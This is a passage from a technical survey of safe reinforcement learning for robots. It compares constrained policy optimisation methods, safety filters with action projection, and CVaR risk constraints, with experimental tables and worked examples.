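| C-TRPO | 0.54 (0.97) | −2.2 (0.88) | −1.9 (0.89) |
| P3O | 7.1 (0.94) | −0.02 (0.64) | 0.36 (0.52) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.5 (0.86) | 1.3 (0.47) | 1.2 (0.45) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11 (0.81) | 0.09 (0.79) | 0.23 (0.75) |
| RCPO | 10 (0.90) | −0.01 (0.85) | 0.21 (0.77) |
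| CPPO-PID | 0.96 (0.91) | −1.8 (0.81) | −0.59 (0.69) |

CPO and C-TRPO, the two methods with recovery steps, were the safest on the Goal tasks and earned negative reward there. The robot loses reward for moving away from a goal, so a negative score means it retreated. A motionless robot would have scored about zero. Videos of the trained policies also show CPO and C-TRPO keeping away from the area with the goals and hazards on Car Goal, and shuffling back and forth near the centre on Car Circle.

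The penalty methods failed in different ways. PPO-Lagrangian earned nearly as much safe reward as SB-TRPO on both Goal tasks, but more than half of its episodes contained a violation. P3O, which has no recovery step, did well on Car Circle but earned almost nothing on Point Goal, where it was also less safe than CPO. CPPO-PID retreated from the goals much as CPO did. So a soft penalty did not always prevent overcaution, and a recovery step cannot be the only cause of it.

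SB-TRPO strikes a better balance than the other methods on the Goal tasks, but its cost is still far from the zero it is designed to reach. On Point Goal, about a third of its episodes were unsafe and its average cost was 18, or an average of more than 50 unsafe steps per unsafe episode. CPO's average cost was lower, at 9.3. On Point Button, even SB-TRPO completed fewer than half of its episodes safely. Touching a hazard adds a cost of 1 and a near miss adds none, so most updates contain little information about how to remove the last violations.

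On Hopper, SB-TRPO loses its advantage over CPO. CPO scored 880 and SB-TRPO 860, and neither had an unsafe episode at the reported precision. Robots that hop slowly are safe and still earn reward, so reducing cost does not stop them from doing the task. FOCOPS, one of the projection methods, scored slightly higher at 970 and was equally safe. C-TRPO shares CPO's recovery step but scored only 17, with a safety probability of 0.82. Among the methods with a learned multiplier, RCPO scored 420 with every episode safe. PPO-Lagrangian scored 510 and TRPO-Lagrangian 72, both with about 40 per cent of episodes unsafe.

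The comparison is uneven because the main SB-TRPO runs estimated advantages directly from the returns of sampled episodes, while the baselines used a learned value network, or critic. Adding a critic to SB-TRPO raised its reward considerably on the Goal tasks but made it somewhat less safe, so the difference did not simply favour SB-TRPO.

### Do recovery steps cause the stall?

Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between each update and the gradients of reward and cost. An update less than 90 degrees from the reward gradient should raise reward, to first order. SB-TRPO's updates lined up well with both the reward gradient and the direction of lower cost. CPO's updates were typically perpendicular to the reward gradient or pointed away from it, so they were not expected to improve reward.

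This matches the mechanism in Example 1. When the limit is zero, CPO is likely to be taking recovery steps whenever the policy has any noticeable cost, and reward has no influence on those updates. CPO's policies on the Goal tasks still had an average cost of 9 to 13, so they were infeasible and cannot have been local optima of the zero-cost problem.

Still, the angles do not prove that a better small change was available to CPO. Each method's angles come from its own training run, so they describe different policies. If reward and cost conflicted sharply at CPO's final policy, SB-TRPO might have made no better progress from there. A direct test would continue training that policy with SB-TRPO's update, but the study reports no such run. A hybrid that kept CPO and C-TRPO but replaced their recovery steps would be nearly as informative, and the study leaves it to future work.

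In the training curves, the baselines level off while SB-TRPO is still improving. On Point Button, SB-TRPO kept gaining in both reward and safety when the experimenters extended training by 125 per cent. More training alone therefore seems unlikely to help the baselines much, and SB-TRPO was still improving when its scores were recorded.

### Relaxing the limit to 15

If recovery steps hold CPO and C-TRPO back, raising the limit should help, because the policies would spend less time in recovery. Wagner and colleagues repeated some of the runs with the baselines' limit raised from 0 to 15. The entries are again safe reward and safety probability, with unsafe episodes counted as zero.

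| Method | Limit | Point Goal | Car Circle | Point Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0 | −1.3 (0.86) | 0.96 (0.99) | −1.2 (0.77) |
| CPO | 15 | 0.29 (0.69) | 8.3 (0.54) | 0.24 (0.61) |
| C-TRPO | 0 | −2.2 (0.88) | 0.54 (0.97) | −1.4 (0.83) |
| C-TRPO | 15 | 1.2 (0.66) | 11 (0.69) | 0.48 (0.58) |
| RCPO | 0 | −0.01 (0.85) | 10 (0.90) | −0.48 (0.84) |
| RCPO | 15 | 1.0 (0.71) | 9.4 (0.61) | 0.43 (0.60) |
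| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0 | 0.09 (0.79) | 11 (0.81) | −0.49 (0.78) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 15 | −0.18 (0.82) | 6.8 (0.44) | 0.29 (0.64) |
| SB-TRPO | None | 1.6 (0.68) | 7.5 (0.99) | 0.33 (0.79) |

CPO and C-TRPO recovered on all three tasks. Only the limit changed between the two sets of runs, so the limit of zero, not a general weakness of these methods, made them retreat. On Point Goal, C-TRPO came close to SB-TRPO in both reward and safety. But a higher limit also makes the problem easier, so the recovery step may not explain all of the improvement. RCPO, which has no recovery step, also improved on Point Goal and Point Push.

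The same limit failed on Swimmer, where CPO's safety probability fell from 0.99 to 0.001 and the other methods in the table had almost no safe episodes either. Wagner and colleagues estimate that learning needs a limit of around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 on Point Push, and well below 1 on the speed-limit and circle tasks. This supports their objection to positive limits, since a designer who wants no accidents would have to find the right limit for each task by trial and error.

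### Why a multiplier cannot come down

A limit of zero causes a different problem for Lagrangian methods. Cost can never be below the limit, so the multiplier never falls, and the increases caused by violations early in training, when the robot moves almost at random, are permanent. In these experiments, the multipliers of PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian started at 0.001 and had a step size of 0.035. With the optimiser used, steady violations move the multiplier by roughly one step size per update, so it could reach about 35 over the 1,000 epochs of training. At that value, an average cost of 0.1 cancels 3.5 units of reward, which is more than SB-TRPO earned per episode on Point Goal.

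The Lagrange multiplier might also be too low for most of training and too high afterwards, which would explain how one family of methods can produce both unsafe and overly cautious behavior in robots. SB-TRPO's $\mu$ plays a similar role, but the algorithm recomputes it from the current gradients, so early accidents have no lasting effect on it. CPPO-PID can lower its multiplier somewhat, because part of it follows the current cost, but the part that accumulates past cost can only grow.

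### How much depends on $\beta$

Theorem 1 applies equally to all values of $\beta$ below 1, but in practice $\beta$ sets the balance between reward and safety, much as a penalty weight does. Wagner and colleagues tried values from 0.6 to 0.9. Smaller values gave more reward at a higher cost, and the results lay roughly along a straight line. Most baselines fell below this line, so some value of $\beta$ gave more reward for the same cost. SB-TRPO's advantage therefore does not depend on choosing $\beta = 0.75$.

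The setting still matters, particularly with a critic:

| Advantage estimates | $\beta$ | Car Goal | Point Goal | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled returns | 0.75 | 1.4 (0.66) | 1.6 (0.68) | 48 (0.98) |
| Critic | 0.75 | 5.9 (0.40) | 5.0 (0.51) | 0.67 (1.00) |
| Critic | 0.80 | 2.3 (0.62) | 1.7 (0.69) | 18 (0.98) |

When SB-TRPO used a critic, raising $\beta$ from 0.75 to 0.80 cut safe reward on Car Goal by more than half and increased the share of safe episodes from 40 to 62 per cent. On Swimmer, the critic reduced reward to almost zero at $\beta=0.75$, though every episode was safe. SB-TRPO can therefore also become overcautious, for reasons unrelated to a recovery phase.

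### Evidence from other groups

So far, only its designers appear to have tested SB-TRPO, but other researchers have tested the baselines at very low limits. *AutoCost* (2023) comes close to isolating the recovery step by setting the limit below zero, after a zero limit failed to eliminate violations. No policy can satisfy a negative limit, so CPO ignores reward at every update. CPO had almost no violations at −0.1 and none at −1, but its reward dropped significantly in both cases, as Example 1 predicts for a method in permanent recovery. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had at a limit of zero.

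Belardinelli, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian struggled with small cost limits, so they raised the limit to 0.5 for their comparison. Even then, in four of the six environments, neither method converged within a million steps. In the other two, which are simple, CPO slowly found the optimal policy at roughly the permitted cost, but PPO-Lagrangian did not converge, which they attribute to its multiplier adapting too slowly. With three runs per method and such short training, the results fit slow learning at least as well as a stall. They also show that CPO can reach the best policy when the limit is low but positive.

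Like SB-TRPO, *SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) improves a policy's safety in increments instead of projecting the policy straight onto the feasible set.

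## Experiments with filters that correct unsafe actions

A safety filter projects single actions instead of whole policies, replacing each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If the filter's model of the robot is right, no unsafe action reaches the motors, even at the start of training. But the correction can remove the information the policy needs to improve.

Suppose that actions above 1 are unsafe and that an executed action $a$ earns $-(a-0.5)^2$, so the best action is 0.5. The policy proposes $u$ and the filter executes the smaller of $u$ and 1. Proposals of 1.49, 1.5 and 5 all become 1 and earn $-0.25$. Lowering any of them to between 0 and 1 would increase the reward, but a small change has no effect, so the learner cannot tell which way to move. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. Aliasing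 does no harm if the best action overall is instead 3, because 1 is then the best safe action and every proposal above 1 leads to it.

Training without the filter and adding it afterwards avoids the problem but creates another. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that the safe action nearest to the best unsafe action may not be the best safe action. If an action $(x,y)$ earns $-(x-2)^2-10(y-x)^2$ and $x$ may not exceed 1, unfiltered training finds $(2,2)$. The filter changes this to $(1,2)$, which earns $-11$, while the safe action $(1,1)$ earns $-1$.

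### What the projection does to the gradient

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built a filter simple enough to differentiate by hand. A neural network predicts how each action will change a safety signal, such as closeness to a wall. If the signal now reads $\bar c$, the predicted reading after action $a$ is $\bar c+g^\top a$, and it must not exceed $C$. When at most one such constraint is active, the nearest safe action to the proposal $u$ is

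$$a=u-\max\Big\{0,\;\frac{g^\top u+\bar c-C}{g^\top g}\Big\}\,g.$$

The loss of gradient follows in four steps:

1. Change an unsafe proposal by a small amount $\Delta u$. While the correction stays active, the executed action changes by $\Delta a=\Delta u-\frac{g^\top\Delta u}{g^\top g}\,g$.
2. If $\Delta u$ points straight across the boundary, it is parallel to $g$. The two terms cancel and the executed action does not change.
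3. If $\Delta u$ runs along the boundary, $g^\top\Delta u$ is zero and the change passes through in full.
4. The matrix that turns $\Delta u$ into $\Delta a$ is the filter's Jacobian. By the chain rule, training multiplies the gradient of the reward by this matrix, so the component across the boundary vanishes before it reaches the policy's parameters.

Each independent active constraint removes one direction in which a robot can learn. With one active constraint, a robot with twelve joint controls can still learn in eleven directions, while a robot with one control has none left. More directions are lost at a corner of the safe set, where several constraints are active at once. Gros and colleagues prove the same for curved boundaries, where the gradient along the remaining directions also weakens. If the safe set is a disc, for example, an action proposed five radii from the centre keeps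 only a fifth of the gradient along the edge.

### Filter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training with such a filter. One is to treat the filter as part of the environment. The critic, or value network, then learns the value of each proposed action in each state, and the algorithm needs no changes. In the one-dimensional example, a perfect critic's estimate would peak at an action of 0.5, fall to $-0.25$ at 1 and stay flat beyond that. A real critic fits this shape imperfectly, and the error can help training if it happens to leave a slope above 1 that points toward the peak.

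Alternatively, the designer can treat the filter as part of the policy. The critic then learns only the value of executed actions, and training differentiates through the projection. The critic has a useful gradient at the boundary, but the projection's Jacobian removes the gradient's component perpendicular to the boundary, however accurate the critic is.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both versions. In each, the filter corrects the action proposed in a given state, and the corrected action leads to a reward and a next state. The versions differ only in whether the filter counts as part of the policy or part of the environment. The proof requires every state to have some safe action and the filter to return a single corrected action, which a convex safe set ensures. It also relies on the filter leaving safe proposals unchanged, which makes any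 safe policy available in both versions.

For some algorithms, even the training updates are the same whether the filter is treated as part of the agent or part of the environment. A method such as A2C samples proposed actions from a stochastic policy, then makes those that do better than expected more likely. Gros and colleagues show that this gives an unbiased gradient if the algorithm uses the probability of the proposed action and the advantage of the executed one. A2C's critic estimates only the values of states, so its updates don't depend on how the filter is treated.

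Random proposals also reduce the effect of aliasing, but only when their mean is near the safe set. If proposals in the one-dimensional example have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16 per cent fall below 1, and most of these earn more than $-0.25$. If the mean is 5 instead, almost none fall below 1.

Deterministic policies have no such samples in their gradient, and the two versions can end at different policies. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a single state of a quadrotor task in which the best action is safe. After 50 updates on a learned critic, neither filtered version's proposals had reached the best action, while unfiltered training had found it. In a navigation example, the best safe action lay on the boundary of the safe set. With the filter in the environment, the proposals settled at an unsafe point that the filter corrects to the best safe action,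 but with the filter in the policy, they got stuck at a corner.

### Charging for corrections

The usual remedy is a soft penalty on the distance between the proposed action $u$ and the corrected action $a$:

$$w\,\lVert u-a\rVert^2.$$

In the one-dimensional example with $w=1$, the penalty is 16 for a proposal of 5 and 0.25 for a proposal of 1.5, so it again pushes the policy to lower its proposal. The filter remains a hard constraint on every action, so a badly chosen weight cannot make the robot unsafe. The penalty also leaves the optimum unchanged if the policy class can represent a deterministic policy that proposes the best safe actions itself, because that policy incurs no penalty. Exactness then doesn't depend on a minimum weight.

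However, squaring the distance makes updates shrink as the proposal approaches the boundary at 1. With a step size of 0.1, each update removes a fifth of the remaining distance. A proposal of 5 reaches 1.05 after 20 updates, but with exact gradients it never gets below 1, where the reward would move it to 0.5. Only noise or critic error can move it across the boundary. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead subtracts the unsquared distance from the reward. That penalty has a constant slope up to the boundary, so a finite step can cross it.

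If the filter is part of the environment, designers subtract the penalty from the reward, and the critic learns to predict current and future corrections. This does not work if the filter is part of the policy, because the Jacobian also removes the penalty's signal, so designers add the distance directly to the policy's training loss. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses such a loss, partly because its linearised filter is less accurate when corrections are large. The loss counts only the current step, and it can push a proposal to the boundary but not into the interior.

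Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic to address both limitations. This second network estimates the discounted sum of future corrections that a proposed action will lead to. Its gradient reaches the policy without passing through the projection, and the critic can favour an interior action now if that means fewer corrections later.

Some methods don't use a penalty. Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, search for a better action inside the safe set and then train the policy to imitate it, so they never differentiate the projection. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) alternates updates that improve the task with blocks of updates that move the policy towards the corrected actions. Instead of setting a penalty weight, the designer chooses how many updates of each kind to run.

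### Results on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested both versions on four simulated tasks. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, steering a point robot past three obstacles to a goal, and controlling a household's battery and heat pump. They used TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, and A2C. They trained each combination seven times and evaluated the runs on ten random seeds. They tuned the algorithms without a filter, kept those settings, and tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2.

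The table gives the average return with TD3. For each remedy it shows the weight with the highest average.

| Task | Filter in environment | Same, reward penalty | Filter in policy | Same, distance loss | Same, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
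| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the version with the filter in the policy had clearly lower returns on three tasks than the unpenalised version with the filter in the environment, and several of its runs failed to converge. With either the distance loss or the penalty critic added, its return at least matched that of the unpenalised version on all four tasks. The penalty critic did better than the distance loss on every task except navigation, where the best safe action usually lies on the boundary of the safe set and moving further inside brings no benefit.

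These comparisons somewhat favour the remedies, because each had four weights to choose from, while the unpenalised versions had one attempt. Returns also varied widely, with standard deviations of around 20 on the navigation task, partly because the obstacles change between episodes. Training took 3.6 to 12 times as long when differentiating through the filter as it did with the filter in the environment.

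The distance loss improved the quadrotor's return but did not make its proposed actions safe. With the loss weighted at 2, the filter still corrected 193 actions per episode, compared with 200 before. It corrected 135 with the penalty critic, and only 46 with a reward penalty and the filter in the environment. This fits the prediction that the distance loss brings proposed actions close to the boundary and leaves them there.

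The reward penalty did not always help. On the energy task, a penalty weight of 1 reduced corrections from 17 per episode to none, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. On the pendulum, the filter had almost nothing to correct by the end of training, and a weight of 2 lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. TD3 adds random noise to its actions while it explores, so even a proposed action exactly on the boundary incurs some penalty during training. This may be why these policies became too cautious, although the penalty does not change the optimum when there is no noise.

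Without a remedy, both versions of A2C gave identical results, as the theory predicts, but those results could still be poor. On the pendulum, A2C scored −177 and needed 170 corrections per episode. A reward penalty raised the score to −24.6 at a weight of 0.5, but only to −156 at a weight of 2. A distance loss on the mean proposal gave scores between −8.0 and −7.1 at every weight. A stochastic policy therefore does not prevent aliasing by itself, and aliasing affected A2C more than TD3 here.

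On the navigation task, every remedy made A2C worse. The reward penalty lowered its return from −19.5 to −22.0 at a weight of 0.1 and to −56.1 at a weight of 2, and corrections rose from 57 to 100 per episode. To explain this, Markgraf and colleagues point to the difficulty of balancing safety against the task and to how well A2C already did without a penalty.

### Quadrotors with a predictive filter

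Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested the reward penalty on a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie. Their filter simulates the drone's motion 20 steps ahead and changes a command if it can't find a safe continuation. They trained PPO with five seeds to fly a figure of eight, a task with a maximum return of 250. The filtered version also started every training episode from a state the filter had certified as safe.

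The returns below come from flights with the filter on. "Violation penalty" means that training used no filter and subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for each violation.

| Training | Return | Steps with violations in training |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 0.22% |
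| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 0.22% |

The filter almost eliminated violations during training. The few that remained came from relaxing the constraints to keep the filter's optimisation solvable. The filter raised return by less than 4 over the best violation penalty, with standard deviations of about 14, so the evidence for a better final policy is weak. Filtered training did learn from less data, with its quickest version passing a return of 200 in a little over half as many steps as the quickest unfiltered one.

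When the experimenters switched the filter off, the return of the policy trained with a weight of 1 fell from 214.1 to 31.2, while that of the policy trained with a weight of 10 stayed at 210.7. The policy trained with the lower weight had evidently learned to rely on corrections, yet it earned the highest return with the filter on. Frequent corrections therefore don't necessarily mean that training is stuck in a local optimum.

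On the real drone, where the maximum return was 375, the best filtered version averaged 316.1 over five flights. Training without a filter gave 311.7 with a violation penalty and 263.5 with no penalty. Neither CPO nor the safety layer from Dalal and colleagues converged on the study's tasks.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes an earlier simulation in which filtered training of a quadrotor converged after 400,000 steps, as fast as training that ignored the constraints. Training with a penalty for violations and no filter took 2 million steps and still produced an unsafe policy. Projection therefore does not necessarily slow learning, even without an obvious remedy for aliasing.

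### A flat region, and how long policies stay in it

In the one-dimensional example, a robot that executes 1 is not at a local optimum of the constrained problem, because executing 0.99 is safe and earns more. The policy's parameters are in a flat region, where no small change to them affects the executed action. By the earlier definitions this is a stall, caused by how the filter maps proposals to actions.

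The stall need not be permanent with a neural network, because the same weights produce proposals in every state. Learning in states where the proposals are safe can therefore change the unsafe proposals in other states. Lin and colleagues describe the consequence as wasted samples and slow convergence, which they expect to be worst early in training. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) go further in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, writing that a projection can keep the optimisation stuck indefinitely.

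In their experiments, the filter's main effect was slower learning. They trained policies by differentiating through a simulator, with ten seeds per task. On a pendulum with a single control, where the projection removes the whole gradient, two runs in ten failed to converge with the filter, compared with one in ten without it. Adding a distance penalty reduced the failures to one in ten, but a difference of one run could easily be chance. The runs that converged reached the same return of −8 with and without the filter, but took an average of 23,360 steps with it and 12,800 without.

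On a quadrotor, the filter lowered the average return from −157 to −333. Walter and colleagues report that several runs learned very slowly or stopped learning, although none counted as failing to converge. Adding a distance penalty restored the return to about the unfiltered level. The penalty does not change the set of safe actions, so the policies trained without it had room to improve, but one cannot tell from a finite training run whether the stalled policies would eventually have improved.

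Walter and colleagues also tested a filter without flat regions, the ray mask, which shrinks all proposals towards the centre of the safe set. If proposals range from −5 to 5 and the safe range is −1 to 1, it can divide every proposal by 5, so that 5 becomes 1 and 1.5 becomes 0.3. The gradient is then a fifth of its usual size but never zero. All 30 runs with the ray mask, across three tasks, converged. On the quadrotor, policies trained with it earned −251, better than with the projection but well short of unfiltered training, so a weak gradient can limit a policy's performance even without flat regions.

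## Experiments with penalties and constraints on rare, severe costs

A limit on average cost treats one disastrous episode like many mildly unsafe ones. Suppose a robot runs ten episodes, nine with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 50. The average cost is 5, well within a limit of 25. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages cost over only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. For these ten episodes, CVaR is 50 for the worst 10 per cent, 25 for the worst 20 per cent and 10 for the worst half.

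If $Z$ is the total cost of an episode, an equivalent formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_\nu\Big\{\nu+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\,Z-\nu\}\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $\nu$ is the cost at the edge of the worst fraction, and the other term adds the average excess above it.

A CVaR constraint requires the CVaR to stay below a limit $d$, so the designer chooses how much tail risk to accept. A CVaR penalty subtracts $\lambda$ times the CVaR from the return, so the designer chooses only the weight $\lambda$ and finds out after training how much tail risk the policy takes. Neither method rules out disasters, because CVaR is an average over the worst episodes. If one episode in 20 has an accident with a cost of 50 and the rest have no cost, the CVaR for the worst 10 per cent is 25, which satisfies any limit above 25.

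### How a cap on tail risk can create a local optimum

The theorems that rule out poor local optima rely on a random choice between two feasible policies also being feasible. This holds for average cost but can fail for CVaR. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between two options. The steady option earns 1 and always costs 25. The gamble earns 2 and costs 50 in one episode out of 20, and otherwise nothing. If CVaR for the worst 10 per cent of episodes is limited to 25, each option meets the limit exactly, but choosing between them at random exceeds it.

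If the agent takes the gamble with probability $p$, it earns $1+p$. For $p$ up to about 0.95, the CVaR is $25+12.5p$, because the worst 10 per cent of episodes consists of the gamble's accidents and steady episodes that each cost 25. Every mixture breaks the limit, so an agent that always picks the steady option is at a true local optimum, even though there is only one state and the policy class contains every policy. If the limit of 25 applied to average cost instead, every mixture would be feasible and always picking the steady option would not be a local optimum.

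With a low enough penalty weight, the agent can escape the local optimum. The reward rises by 1 per unit of $p$ and the CVaR by 12.5, so a local search moves towards the gamble only when $\lambda$ is below 0.08. A search with a larger weight never reaches the gamble, which is the best choice at every weight because its CVaR is no higher than that of the steady option.

### What the theory guarantees

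Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, gave early policy gradient methods for CVaR constraints. They treat the threshold $\nu$ as an extra variable and update it together with the policy and a multiplier. They also add the cost accumulated so far to the state, because further cost counts towards the excess only once the total has passed $\nu$. They prove convergence to a locally optimal policy, assuming smoothness conditions and that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare.

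The example shows why a stronger guarantee is hard to get. With $\nu=25$, the right value for the steady option, the expression inside the braces is 25 for the steady option and 37.5 for the gamble, so the gamble looks infeasible. With $\nu=0$, it is 25 for the gamble and 250 for the steady option. An algorithm that adjusts $\nu$ in small steps can stay with whichever option it started from. Convergence proofs also often cap the multiplier. If the multiplier reaches the cap while the policy is still over the limit, the updates can also converge to a spurious fixed point, which does not solve the constrained problem.

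Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, point out that earlier work, such as that of Chow and colleagues, does not show a meaningful relation between the original problem and its Lagrangian version. Optimized certainty equivalents are risk measures that replace the excess term in the CVaR formula with other functions. For each fixed value of the extra variable $t$, the problem becomes an ordinary CMDP with altered rewards, and the duality gap is zero under Slater's condition. Lee and colleagues assume that this condition holds throughout a range of values around the best $t$. A small gap remains for neural network policies, as in an ordinary CMDP. The policy updates can use a standard algorithm such as PPO.

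Lee and colleagues' result compares optimal values, so it does not rule out poor local optima in $t$ or in the network's weights. They also apply the risk measure to individual steps, weighted by how often the policy visits them, instead of to whole episodes. If each of the ten episodes lasts 1,000 steps and the bad one contains 50 unsafe steps that cost 1 each, the CVaR for the worst 10 per cent of steps is 0.05, ignoring discounting. Spreading the same 50 unsafe steps evenly over the ten episodes leaves that figure unchanged but lowers the CVaR over episodes from 50 to 5. The per-step measure therefore detects a single very costly step, but not a concentration of small costs in one episode.

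### When caution prevents learning

An agent that avoids every uncertain state never learns which of them are safe. Suppose the cost limit is 5 and a route's true cost is 4, but a cautious agent initially estimates it as 8. The agent avoids the route, so it collects no data there and keeps the wrong estimate.

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested a remedy for this. They started from WCSAC, a version of the standard Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) method that learns the distribution of future cost and applies a learned multiplier to its CVaR. Their method, ORAC, trains the policy in the same way but collects data with a bolder one:

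1. It trains several cost networks on the same data and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.
2. It lowers the cost estimate and raises the reward estimate in proportion to the disagreement.
3. It reduces the multiplier when the lowered cost estimate is under the limit, and increases it when the estimate is over.
4. It shifts the average action towards higher optimistic reward and lower optimistic cost. The permitted shift shrinks to zero over training.

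For example, if two cost networks estimate the route's cost as 4 and 8, the average is 6 and the standard deviation is 2. In the main test, ORAC subtracts two standard deviations from the average and explores as if the cost were 2.

The main test is a small maze with two paths to a goal. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a hidden guard is present. The long path always costs 4. The CVaR, or average cost over the worst 5 per cent of episodes, must not exceed 5, so only the long path is feasible. A method that constrains average cost may take the short path, which costs 4.7 on average when the guard appears 15 per cent of the time and 3.8 when it appears 10 per cent of the time. The table shows how many of ten training runs ended on the long path.

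| Method | Guard present 15% of the time | Guard present 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with a multiplier on average cost | 0 | 0 |
| WCSAC | 6 | 3 |
| ORAC | 10 | 8 |

In the failed WCSAC run that McCarthy and colleagues show, the agent takes neither path. Slow learning is unlikely to explain the failures at the higher guard probability. The reported average training times count each failure as the full 500,000 steps, which implies that WCSAC's six successful runs averaged about 180,000 steps. The four failed runs had well over twice as many steps to learn.

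WCSAC and ORAC were given the same problem, cost limit and rule for training the policy, and differed only in how they chose actions during data collection. This points to missing data more than to a local optimum. McCarthy and colleagues blame an overestimate of the long path's cost, but they do not report what the cost networks predicted there. ORAC is also optimistic about reward, which could explain the result equally well. The agent loses 1 for each of the first 32 steps and gains 16 only at the goal, so the reward gives little guidance to an agent that never gets there. The researchers had already added a bonus of 1 in one corner to draw agents towards the long path. They did not restart a frozen WCSAC policy with ORAC's exploration, which would have been the cleanest test.

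The methods did about equally well on two Safety Gymnasium tasks with shortened episodes and a CVaR limit of 10. The table gives each agent's average reward, with its CVaR in brackets.

| Task and fraction of worst episodes | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, half | 33.8 (8.7) | 34.2 (8.9) |
| PointGoal, quarter | 32.1 (10.6, over) | 32.8 (10.0) |
| PointButton, half | 14.2 (11.9, over) | 13.9 (9.6) |
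| PointButton, quarter | 10.1 (11.4, over) | 11.2 (12.7, over) |

The differences in reward are smaller than the spread between runs, so there is no sign that WCSAC was trapped in a local optimum on these tasks. In a simulation of a building's energy use with random power cuts, ORAC earned a reward of −1,299, compared with −1,418 for WCSAC, and both methods met the cost limit.

Pessimism about reward can even encourage exploration. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) gives more weight to the episodes in which the agent earned least. In six Safety Gym environments, moderate pessimism improved exploration and, with a cost constraint, gave more reward at the permitted cost. A plausible reason is that an agent that stands still earns little reward but incurs no cost, so extra weight on low-reward episodes pushes it to move, whereas extra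 weight on high-cost episodes would push it to stop.

### A plain penalty for each accident

Few experiments directly compare a penalty for violations with a limit on risk. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) is one of the earlier ones. Its method trains one policy for the task and another for getting out of danger. A safety network, which first learns from recorded accidents, estimates the probability of a future violation, and the recovery policy takes over when that probability is too high. The baselines included a plain penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each violation, and three methods with a learned multiplier. Thananjeyan and colleagues included the plain penalty for its "surprising efficacy and simplicity", although it used neither the safety network nor the recorded accidents.

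The Recovery RL experiments used six simulated tasks, four in navigation and two in which a gripper had to lift a block without toppling others. A violation ended the episode. The score, over ten runs per method, was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each count. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method, although on the gripper tasks it did so only when it planned recoveries with a learned dynamics model. The baselines tended to complete the task about as often but had many more violations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a separate recovery policy prevents violations during training, but weak evidence about policies that get stuck.

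The plain penalty also needed careful tuning, and the best weight ranged from 20 on one task to 3,000 on another. Part of the reason is that crashing can increase the robot's total reward. In the two simplest navigation tasks, the robot starts about 50 units from the goal, and each step's reward is minus its distance from the goal. A crash ends the episode, so crashing at the start avoids losing about 1,000 over the next 20 steps, and the penalty has to be larger than that. Thananjeyan and colleagues left the plain penalty out of their experiment on a real surgical robot, where Recovery RL beat a Lagrangian method and unconstrained training.

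The recovery policy acts as a filter on the task policy's actions. When it overrode an action, the researchers recorded the action the task policy had proposed, not the one the robot executed. Without this relabelling, the task policy could not learn what its own proposals led to, and the robot rarely completed the task.

### Learned penalties when the limit is unattainable

If a designer sets a limit that no policy can meet while doing the task, a Lagrangian method keeps raising its multiplier and reward collapses. The resulting policy is infeasible, so it is not a local optimum of the constrained problem.

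*Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2020) treats limits on cost as soft. Its method, MetaL, learns both the penalty multiplier and the multiplier's step size. After each update, it adjusts the step size to reduce the value network's prediction error on held-out data. When violations persist, the step size shrinks towards zero, so the multiplier settles and training continues with an almost fixed penalty. The error that MetaL minimises doesn't account for how much violation the designer would accept, so it is partly luck if the multiplier settles at a useful value.

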